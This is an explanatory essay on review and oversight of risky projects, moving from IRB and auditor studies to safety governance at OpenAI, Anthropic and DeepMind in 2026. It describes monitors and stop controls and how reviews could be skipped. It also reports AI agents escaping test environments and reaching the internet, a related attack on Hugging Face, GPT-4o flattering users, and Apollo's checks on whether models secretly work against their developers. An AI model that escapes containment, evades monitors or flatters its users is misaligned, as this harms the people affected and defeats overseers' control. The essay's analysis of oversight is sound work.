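Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A person approves the project only if their error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If five people judge independently and any one of them can act, the project goes ahead 58% of the time.

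If the same five people, with no better judgment, sit on a review board and must follow the majority vote, the chance of approval falls to 3%, because three of them would have to make a large error in the same direction at once. The board would also wrongly refuse a good project, with a true value of +1, only 3% of the time. If approval required all five to agree, they would wrongly refuse that project 58% of the time, because any one member could block it.

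These figures assume that the members' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, at least one of the five approves the harmful project about 41% of the time, and a majority does about 11% of the time. If all five make the same error, both figures are 16%, and the board is no better than one person. Members can easily make the same error if they all read the same test results, such as the Anthropic audits that gave no warning of severe misbehaviour in 2026.

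Several separate boards can also bring back part of the problem. If five companies are considering the same harmful project and each has its own independent board of five, the chance that at least one board approves is about 15%. Similarly, a researcher who can move abroad after a refusal gets another chance at approval.

When a vote isn't possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people allow for the curse themselves. Someone who wants to go ahead should ask why nobody else has, and act only if the project looks clearly, not just slightly, better than doing nothing. They also suggest imagining how the others would vote. Both methods require people to doubt their own enthusiasm, which is hard for a scientist who hopes to be first.

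The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for all. If each of the five also adds 0.5 to their estimate because they would gain from going ahead, a single person approves the harmful project 31% of the time, and at least one of the five approves it 84% of the time. A majority vote among these five still approves it 17% of the time. The reviewers should therefore not be the people who would profit, or their close colleagues.

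Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many people who defied their contemporaries turned out to be right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the judgement of most people with access to them. They reply to this objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been too obedient for other reasons. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes up their admission that history does not clearly favour conformity.

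The objection is strongest where reviewers are too cautious as a group, because a majority vote cannot correct a fear that most of them share. It is weaker for experiments on other people than for leaks, because someone who skips a safety review is avoiding outside judgement, whereas Ellsberg was exposing a decision to it.

A funding body or company could test this model cheaply by asking several reviewers to score the same past proposals independently. For proposals whose outcomes are known, the scores would show how often a single reviewer would have approved a harmful project and how often reviewers made the same errors.

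### Being caught

Some people know that they need permission and go ahead anyway. Suppose a team values an early start at G, has a probability p of being caught and would then lose L. If it cares only about the average result, it goes ahead when

G > p × L

If the team's gain is G = 10 and its chance of being caught is p = 0.2, the penalty must exceed 50 to deter it. If p doubles to 0.4, a penalty just over 25 is enough. Delay weakens a penalty. With p at 0.2, if the team discounts the future at 10% a year and expects to wait five years for punishment, the penalty must exceed about 81.

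Now suppose the official penalty is 60, which is enough for p = 0.2 because the expected loss is 12. But the authorities are lenient when an experiment works, as they were in the insulin gene case, and the team expects a penalty of only 15 after a success. If it has an even chance of success, its expected loss is

0.2 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 15) = 7.5

This is less than 10, so the team goes ahead. A team that is 90% sure of success expects to lose only 3.9. Leniency after success therefore most encourages the most confident people, who in the model of acting alone are also the most likely to have misjudged the project.

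Success may also restore some of the deterrence, at least for scientists, because publishing a result makes a breach easier to discover.

Han and colleagues included a chance of being caught in their race. A team caught working unsafely loses its earnings for that round. This penalty matters a great deal in a long race, where most of the money comes from the rounds, but it is trivial in one of their short races, where each round offers 4 to be shared and the final prize is 10,000. Even if a caught team earns nothing in any later round, the result does not change, because the team can still win the prize. A fine on current sales would have the same weakness if a company expected the next model to dominate the market.

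The formula assumes that the team knows it is breaking a rule and has a rough idea of its chance of being caught, so it doesn't apply to honest mistakes like Ullrich's first one. L is also limited, because a researcher has only one career to lose and a company can't pay more than it is worth. For a possible catastrophe, p × L may never be large enough, and the only reliable protection is to make the work impossible to start without permission.

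Outsiders rarely know p, the probability that a breach is caught, but a company could estimate it by planting harmless breaches, such as a test run with an expired approval, and counting how many its staff found. If it then checked a random half of its projects more often, it could see whether real breaches became rarer in that half. In the Dutch survey, researchers who expected reviewers to notice fraud were less likely to report having committed it. This is consistent with the prediction that breaches become rarer as p rises, but the survey could not test it.

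### Inside a single company

Race models treat each company as a single decision-maker. Two teams in one company share its profits, so the enmity between them should be low, and Armstrong's formula then predicts little corner-cutting. In practice they may compete hard for computing power and promotions. A manager can also subject teams to the pressure of competing with another company by setting a launch date, whatever the safety team thinks of that rival.

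In the model of acting alone, the risk depends on how many people can act without anyone else's agreement, however large the company is. At xAI, one employee could change Grok's instructions. If a second, independent person must approve such a change, the chance that a harmful one goes through falls from 16% to about 2.5%. But if someone can ask any of four colleagues for the second signature, the chance that at least two of the five would approve it is 18%. The rule works much better if the company names the second person beforehand, and worse if both people report to the same impatient manager.

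The penalty formula is the least suited to a company, because the gain and the loss often go to different people. A manager may get a promotion for launching on time, while the company pays most of the fine two years later. If the manager bears a tenth of the loss, the company's penalty in the first example has to exceed 500, rather than 50, to deter the manager. The company also decides how hard to look for breaches, and its leaders may prefer not to find one just before a launch. Even a careful search may not help if the person who finds a breach doesn't report it. Experiments suggest that auditors report more truthfully when they are independent of the company they audit.

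## Experiments on pressure and on reviewers

Auditors are needed because people sometimes misreport their own work, and a target can make misreporting more likely. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested the effect of targets on 154 undergraduates by giving some of them a goal they would usually miss.

### Falling just short of a goal

The students had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters. They did this seven times with different letters. Some were told to do their best, and others had a goal of nine words a round, which only about one person in ten had managed in a trial run. A third group had the same goal and could earn $2 each time they reached it.

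Afterwards the students checked their words with a Scrabble dictionary and, for each round, ticked a box to say whether they had made nine valid words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, and the third group paid themselves from an envelope of cash. The students had good reason to think nobody could catch a lie, but an extra round had used different letters for each student, so the researchers could match the workbooks to the answer sheets without knowing anyone's name.

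| Instruction | Students | Made at least one false claim | False claims in rounds with eight valid words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 11% | 4 of 27 |
| Make nine words | 44 | 23% | 10 of 29 |
| Make nine words for $2 | 53 | 30% | 16 of 33 |

Most students never made a false claim. Those who did were usually close to the goal, averaging 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5 in the rounds where they admitted failure. The evidence that goals increased lying is stronger for the goal with money than for the goal alone, whose effect was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The experiment did not show that adding money made students more dishonest than the goal alone.

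Some of the false claims were probably slips, since a student with nine words on the page could easily overlook an invalid one. But careless students should also have failed to claim some of their successes. The students with goals erred in their own favour significantly more often than against themselves, while the others did not.

Only one student took money without first claiming to have earned it, and that student took one dollar. Students who wanted more money first ticked the box to claim they had earned it, then took what the form entitled them to. Schweitzer and colleagues think the lie made it easier to justify taking the money.

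The goals did not significantly increase the number of valid words either, perhaps because one minute left little time for extra effort. In most research, hard goals do improve performance. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting, later accused its critics of poor scholarship, and the critics replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009). The two sides disagreed about how common the side effects are in real companies, which cannot be determined from a word game.

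### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, studied events in which luck prevented a failure. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one.

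In a second experiment, everyone saw the same data on past failures, but one group also learned about earlier near-misses. That group made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the calculated risk from the risk people feel, which falls after a near-miss even if the odds have not changed.

Their results help to explain the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before the Challenger disaster. Engineers were worried at first, but the shuttles came back, and each flight with damaged seals made the next one easier to accept. On a cold morning in January 1986, the seals failed and seven astronauts died.

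In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. They had reviewed the damage before each flight and approved it as an acceptable risk, so a complete set of signatures would not have prevented the accident. Her explanation does not rule out pressure. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, and their own managers overruled them after NASA officials objected.

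The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Engineers and managers had grown more comfortable with each safe return, as Engineers Ireland describes. A safe landing is some evidence that the risk is low, but if each strike had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, seven safe landings in a row would still happen 48% of the time.

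Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied responses to near-misses using examples such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. They found that people relax if they see the event as a disaster that did not happen, and take more care if they see it as one that almost did. Managers can influence this. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that NASA staff recorded near-misses better in periods when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. He did not assign those periods at random, so other changes at NASA may have helped.

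Rating a stranger described in a short story is easier than judging a colleague. NASA staff who had worked with the lucky manager might have known how poor the decision was, or might have liked the manager too much to admit it.

### Unsafe moves in a race

The best recent experiment on the trade-off between speed and safety is an online race by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players often chose the faster, unsafe move even when the risk of losing everything was high. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the prize was 100 points. Two players who always played safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always played unsafe would expect about 27 points each if the risk of losing everything was 60%, and only 7 if it was 90%.

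A player who had fallen behind had more reason to make unsafe moves. An unsafe move earned 1.4 more points in each round whatever the opponent did, and losers were exempt from setbacks, so a likely loser could collect the extra points at little risk. This may explain some of the behaviour that looks like fear of falling behind. An AI company in second place has no such protection, because its models can cause an accident whether or not it wins.

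Both of Fernández Domingos and Han's registered predictions failed. They found the apparent influence of the opponent's moves only when they explored the data afterwards, and they warn against treating it as causal. A follow-up could pair some players with a computer opponent that plays unsafe at random moments and give others no opponent.

Role-playing games can include more of the real setting. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a game in which participants play governments and technology companies competing to build advanced AI. The paper reports the reflections of the people who ran the games. These reflections offer ideas about how races unfold, but without a comparison group they can't show how competition affects safety.

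### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

Since 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

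Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and an auditor known to be strict would lose customers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They kept 240 of 473 plants, chosen at random, under the old system. They assigned each of the other 233 a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

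Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

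The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new arrangement. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, because the same firms' honesty depended on who chose and paid them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is harder to tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when they began to reward accuracy, which suggests that the reward helped. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old system soon after someone repeated their measurements there. But neither comparison was randomised.

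Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the drop, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so moderately dirty plants had little to fear from an honest report. The average also depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

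### An invented device and an invented board

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested IRBs by trying to deceive them. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a company, a researcher and a product to help women heal after surgery. PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing* names the product as Adhesiabloc. The investigators forged the researcher's CV and medical licence and sent the proposal to three independent IRBs, which review studies for outside companies.

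One board approved the trial unanimously, and its minutes describe the product as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the product, and nobody at the board checked this in the FDA's online database. The proposal mentioned animal studies, but the board approved the trial without seeing any results from them. The board mainly asked for a consent form that a ten-year-old could read.

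The other two boards asked questions too detailed for the investigators to answer. A member of one called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and an employee of the other called it "junk". Both boards found the proposal's weaknesses by reading it closely, but neither questioned the researcher's forged CV and licence.

ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* names the approving board as Coast IRB, a company in Colorado. Coast said afterwards that it had relied on its members' professional credentials and was reforming its review.

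The investigators had picked boards that required little initial paperwork, so one approval out of three is not an estimate of how often IRBs fail. But an unscrupulous company needs only one lenient board, and companies can choose among independent boards much as the Gujarat plants chose among auditors. A board that wants their business has a reason to be quick and agreeable.

The investigators also set up an invented IRB with a website, a mailbox for an address and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" They registered it with HHS through an online form. The department then accepted the invented company's formal promise to follow the rules on human research, in which the company named the invented board as its reviewer. A real company sent this board a proposal to add a clinic to a trial involving surgery, and five others enquired. The investigators turned the company down and destroyed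 its documents.

HHS had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 such promises a month, and they did not check whether the information was true. Officials thought further checks were not worthwhile because a fraud would probably be discovered when the company applied for federal money. But a company can use its registration for other purposes. Staff at one of the boards that refused the trial said the HHS number on the company's website had made it look credible.

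### Different answers and long waits

Goldman and Katz (1982), in *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards*, asked IRBs at 22 American universities to review the same three medical proposals. The boards applied ethical and scientific standards inconsistently. Such evidence on how IRBs treat honest proposals is the best argument against adding more boards to make review harder to fool.

A later study also measured the delay. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) describe their attempt to get one low-risk study approved at 43 clinics for American veterans. The study qualified for a shortened review under federal rules. Ten sites gave it one, 31 required a full review, one exempted it from review and one rejected it as too risky.

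Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The researchers spent about 4,680 hours of staff time on it, more than two years of full-time work for one person. About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly over the wording of the consent form. Only 12% of the sites required any change to the procedures or substance of the study.

People can die because of these delays if the research leads to a better treatment. *A method to estimate the cost in lives of ethics board review of biomedical research* (Whitney and Schneider, 2011) proposes a way to count these deaths. For example, if a new treatment will save 1,000 lives a year and review delays it by three months, about 250 people die who would otherwise have lived. Reviewers have more reason to fear approving a bad study than delaying a good one, because nobody can identify the people who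 die from a delay, whereas a patient who dies in a badly reviewed trial can be identified and the family may sue.

A proposal can wait a long time for approval without being read carefully. In 1996 GAO found that some IRBs spent only one or two minutes on each review, as Kutz recalled in his testimony. GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* found that pressures of time and resources weakened the boards. Most of the delay at the veterans' clinics came from repeating the same process 43 times, which is a good reason to have one board review a study for all its sites. American rules have required a single board for most federally funded studies at several sites since 2020. However, that board could be a lax one, such as the board that approved Adhesiabloc.

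The veterans' study was also harmless, so it cannot show whether boards agree more about dangerous experiments, though the GAO test suggests they may not.

### How far the results apply to an AI company

The word game most resembles safety testing at an AI company when the testers have a launch date to meet and nobody repeats their tests. The game concerned false reports, not skipped reviews. If the same pressure affects AI companies, their test scores should cluster just below the level that would delay a release, as the pollution readings did in Gujarat. Outsiders could look for this in system cards, but only where a company set a numerical limit before testing. Managers have most reason for care when a team has nearly finished its safety work by the deadline, because a team that has barely started is less likely to pretend that it has finished.

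OpenAI's staff saw test agents reach the internet in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the tests continued. This resembles the near-miss experiments, although there is no evidence that the lack of harm reassured staff. Past near misses should reassure an AI company even less than they should have reassured NASA, because the company may be testing a more capable model a few months later. A company could reduce the effect of luck on its judgement by having someone assess a risky decision before its outcome is known.

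The Gujarat trial is the best evidence here about reviewers, because it involved real businesses with money at stake. Re-checks would work for some AI tests, since a second laboratory can run the same hacking test on the same model and compare the scores. A judgement that a planned safeguard is good enough would be harder to re-check, because there is no true reading to compare it with. Randomly assigning testers to companies would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. Few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and companies would be reluctant to show their secrets to a tester they had not chosen.

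Paying auditors independently may be easier to copy. Some AI laws require outside auditors, and a company that can choose and pay its own may get reports as favourable as those the Gujarat plants got. METR was not paid, but it admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected how it wrote about OpenAI. The problem is greater for a company's own safety staff, who depend on the company for their salaries, as Boeing's reviewers did.

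Among colleagues, false statements about earlier approvals are a much greater danger than forged licences. The board that approved Adhesiabloc could have found out with a quick search that the FDA had never cleared it. Helen Toner made that kind of check at OpenAI when she asked for the Deployment Safety Board's papers on GPT-4. A company could test its reviewers by putting a false claim of earlier approval in a practice file and seeing whether anyone looked it up.

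Delays like those at the veterans' clinics would be unworkable for an AI company that releases a model every few months, and they could be dangerous. When GPT-4o began flattering its users in April 2025, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on a Sunday night. A reviewer who wanted to see the wording first might have prolonged the harm. The re-checks in Gujarat took place after the audits and delayed nobody. An AI company could also check most routine changes afterwards, but a test that might let a model break into someone else's computers needs to be reviewed beforehand.

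## Who can stop a test or a release at an AI company

At the largest AI companies, almost everyone who can stop a test or a release before it happens works for the company or sits on one of its boards. By the end of 2026, some outsiders could see and publish far more than they could a year earlier, but they still could not stop a test or a release.

### OpenAI's advisers, managers and directors

The Safety Advisory Group can only advise OpenAI's leaders. It bases its advice on how much risk would remain with the planned safeguards in place, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

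OpenAI has reorganised the safety staff below that group. In August 2026 it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to the blogger aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. A safety manager who wanted to halt a training run might therefore have to challenge a project led by their boss's boss. Placing safety under research may also help, since safety staff who work closely with researchers are likely to hear about problems sooner.

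The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. That restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware permitted the change in return for 20 concessions. When directors decide a safety question, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

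Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also held up other models by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that people outside an AI company's management can delay a release. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why.

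The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the company. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter does not, and Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026, is only a non-voting observer there, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano previously worked on AI standards for the US government.

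Outsiders can be sure that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has power over releases, but it is less clear whether the committee could stop a test. Its remit includes the development of models, but OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety and security decision.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as version 3.0 in February 2026. The company now publishes Risk Reports that estimate the danger from all its deployed models and explain why it is going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the ordinary decisions.

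According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic needs further approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. The Trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic and can appoint most of its directors. A second check makes sense here because competition tempts companies to argue that rivals are taking the same risks anyway. But Anthropic's managers write the justification, and they could avoid the check by calling the total risk low.

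Anthropic (2026) has since expanded the Trust's role. Under version 3.2, from April 2026, the Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, can approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects, and must receive regular briefings. The power over reviewers could matter more than the briefings, because plants in the Gujarat trial that chose their own auditors got flattering readings. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it gives no reviewer the right to demand a pause.

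Google DeepMind publishes less about who makes these decisions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. If a model reaches one, Google's staff must argue in writing that it is safe enough. An internal governance body must accept the argument before general release, and the framework gives no one outside the company a veto.

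### Arguing that a model is safe enough

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop and to deploy, and that safety cases could also inform decisions about internal use.

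Suppose OpenAI wants to start reinforcement learning on an imaginary model called Heron. The team claims that the training will not harm anyone outside the company because Heron cannot reach the internet, monitors would notice if it did, and staff could then stop it in time. A reviewer can ask for evidence for each of these three supporting claims. If OpenAI had needed a written argument like this for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, someone would have had to write that monitors were watching the agents. A reviewer who asked to see the alerts would then have learned that the monitors were not running.

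Good evidence is hard to get. Before OpenAI resumed its most advanced training in October 2026, it had AI agents look for ways out of its training environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI reported in November that it had since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This supports the third claim only in part, because someone must first notice the problem and give the command.

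OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would let several senior people each veto a training run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, lists them as a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is a good idea because the people who gain from a fast run would lose something if it went wrong.

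Adding vetoes blocks more good runs as well as more harmful ones. In the model of people acting alone, each reviewer misjudged a proposal about 16% of the time. At that rate, three independent reviewers with a veto each would let through only 0.4% of harmful runs but block about 40% of good ones. Three executives working to the same launch date are hardly independent, however, so the second and third vetoes would make less difference than they would with independent reviewers.

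OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that rigorous ones are harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A company could therefore produce a long, tidy document whose main claims nobody knows how to test.

### One model from training to release

Heron's route through OpenAI has at least four points where someone could skip or overrule a review.

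The guidelines apply to frontier reinforcement learning, so a manager could avoid safety review at the start of training by describing the run as a small experiment. The manager could also start the run while the safety case is still a draft. OpenAI has begun to put the guidelines into practice but expects to change them, so a breach might be hard to prove.

Once training is under way, it should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. But the run continues if an employee acknowledges the alert and wrongly dismisses it, much as the staff on call did in June 2026. The team could also change Heron's rewards after the leaders read the safety case.

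If Heron crosses the "Critical" capability threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. But this depends on someone testing for the threshold, so a team can delay the requirement by delaying the test. *Not For Private Gain* adds that the framework, last updated in April 2025, does not specify the safeguards for a Critical model. A reviewer would therefore have no agreed standard to measure Heron against.

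Heron must pass a safety review before employees use it for practical work. At that point, it may gain access to their internal messages, code and much more of the internet. But OpenAI writes that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which seems to allow a review that involves neither. A team could also delay the review by describing its use of Heron as research, even as more and more colleagues start using it.

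Before the release, OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or treat a later version, Heron 1.1, as too small a change to need new reports. The Safety and Security Committee can still halt the release if it learns of the problem before the launch. This is the only point on Heron's route where people outside OpenAI's management clearly hold a veto.

The steps before wide internal use are the safety case, the monitoring rules, the safeguards for Critical models and the new stage review. The other two companies also have some review at this point. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In early 2026, Anthropic held back an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for a 24-hour alignment review before giving it to employees widely, and described this as a first. A day is enough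 to find an obvious fault in a model, but probably not one that appears only after weeks of work on the company's systems.

### Evaluators with company laptops

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff. METR is in the highest of three tiers of outside evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission.

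Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's internal design. METR may say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. These terms are a clear improvement on those of the July inquiry at OpenAI, where the company could remove any information that was not already public.

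Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which relies on donations, fits this requirement well. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, fits it less well because it is a consulting firm that partners with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers.

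Six people also have a great deal to read. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He would still rather have the six than nobody. Their reports will be most useful if METR also lists what it had no time to examine.

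Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In October OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to Mint. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of finished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will examine models' inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

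The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to find out whether a model could secretly work against its developers. It will check four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that hard tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. In effect, Apollo will test parts of a safety case that OpenAI would otherwise have judged for itself.

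In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

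If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo's researchers must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to an NPR report in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards for these assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. But an employee who fears retaliation is unlikely to approach an assessor who must tell OpenAI first.

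### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a very large model. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the danger that a model gets round human oversight during internal use. The company has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but no official has to approve a model at any point.

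Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the term is defined narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. An incident can also count if, outside a test designed to elicit deception, a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether agents that escaped from a hacking test meet that description.

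The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under the simple formula for deterrence, a company that stood to gain more than that from a breach would go ahead even if it were certain to be fined once, unless it also feared for its reputation.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI chose its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not its *Preparedness Framework*, as the document it must follow under SB 53. Not For Private Gain points out that the *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from experts. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does require a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. An investigator who had that justification could check whether OpenAI carried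 on after one of those conditions was met.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature first passed a version that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature later agreed to drop that ban, which was the part closest to a veto over releases. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires.

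The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has chosen to follow, a company also gives the Commission a report on a model's safety by the time it puts the model on the European market. But a company does not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and the law largely exempts models that a company uses only for research and development before bringing them to market. The law would probably not have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

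Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. It may still have had some effect, because OpenAI cited it when announcing the four assessors. However, OpenAI judged by its own terms that it was keeping the pledge.

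### Protection for employees who speak up

If managers skip a review, an employee may be the only person who knows and objects. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish certain employees for reporting that it has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe this. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on their reports, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

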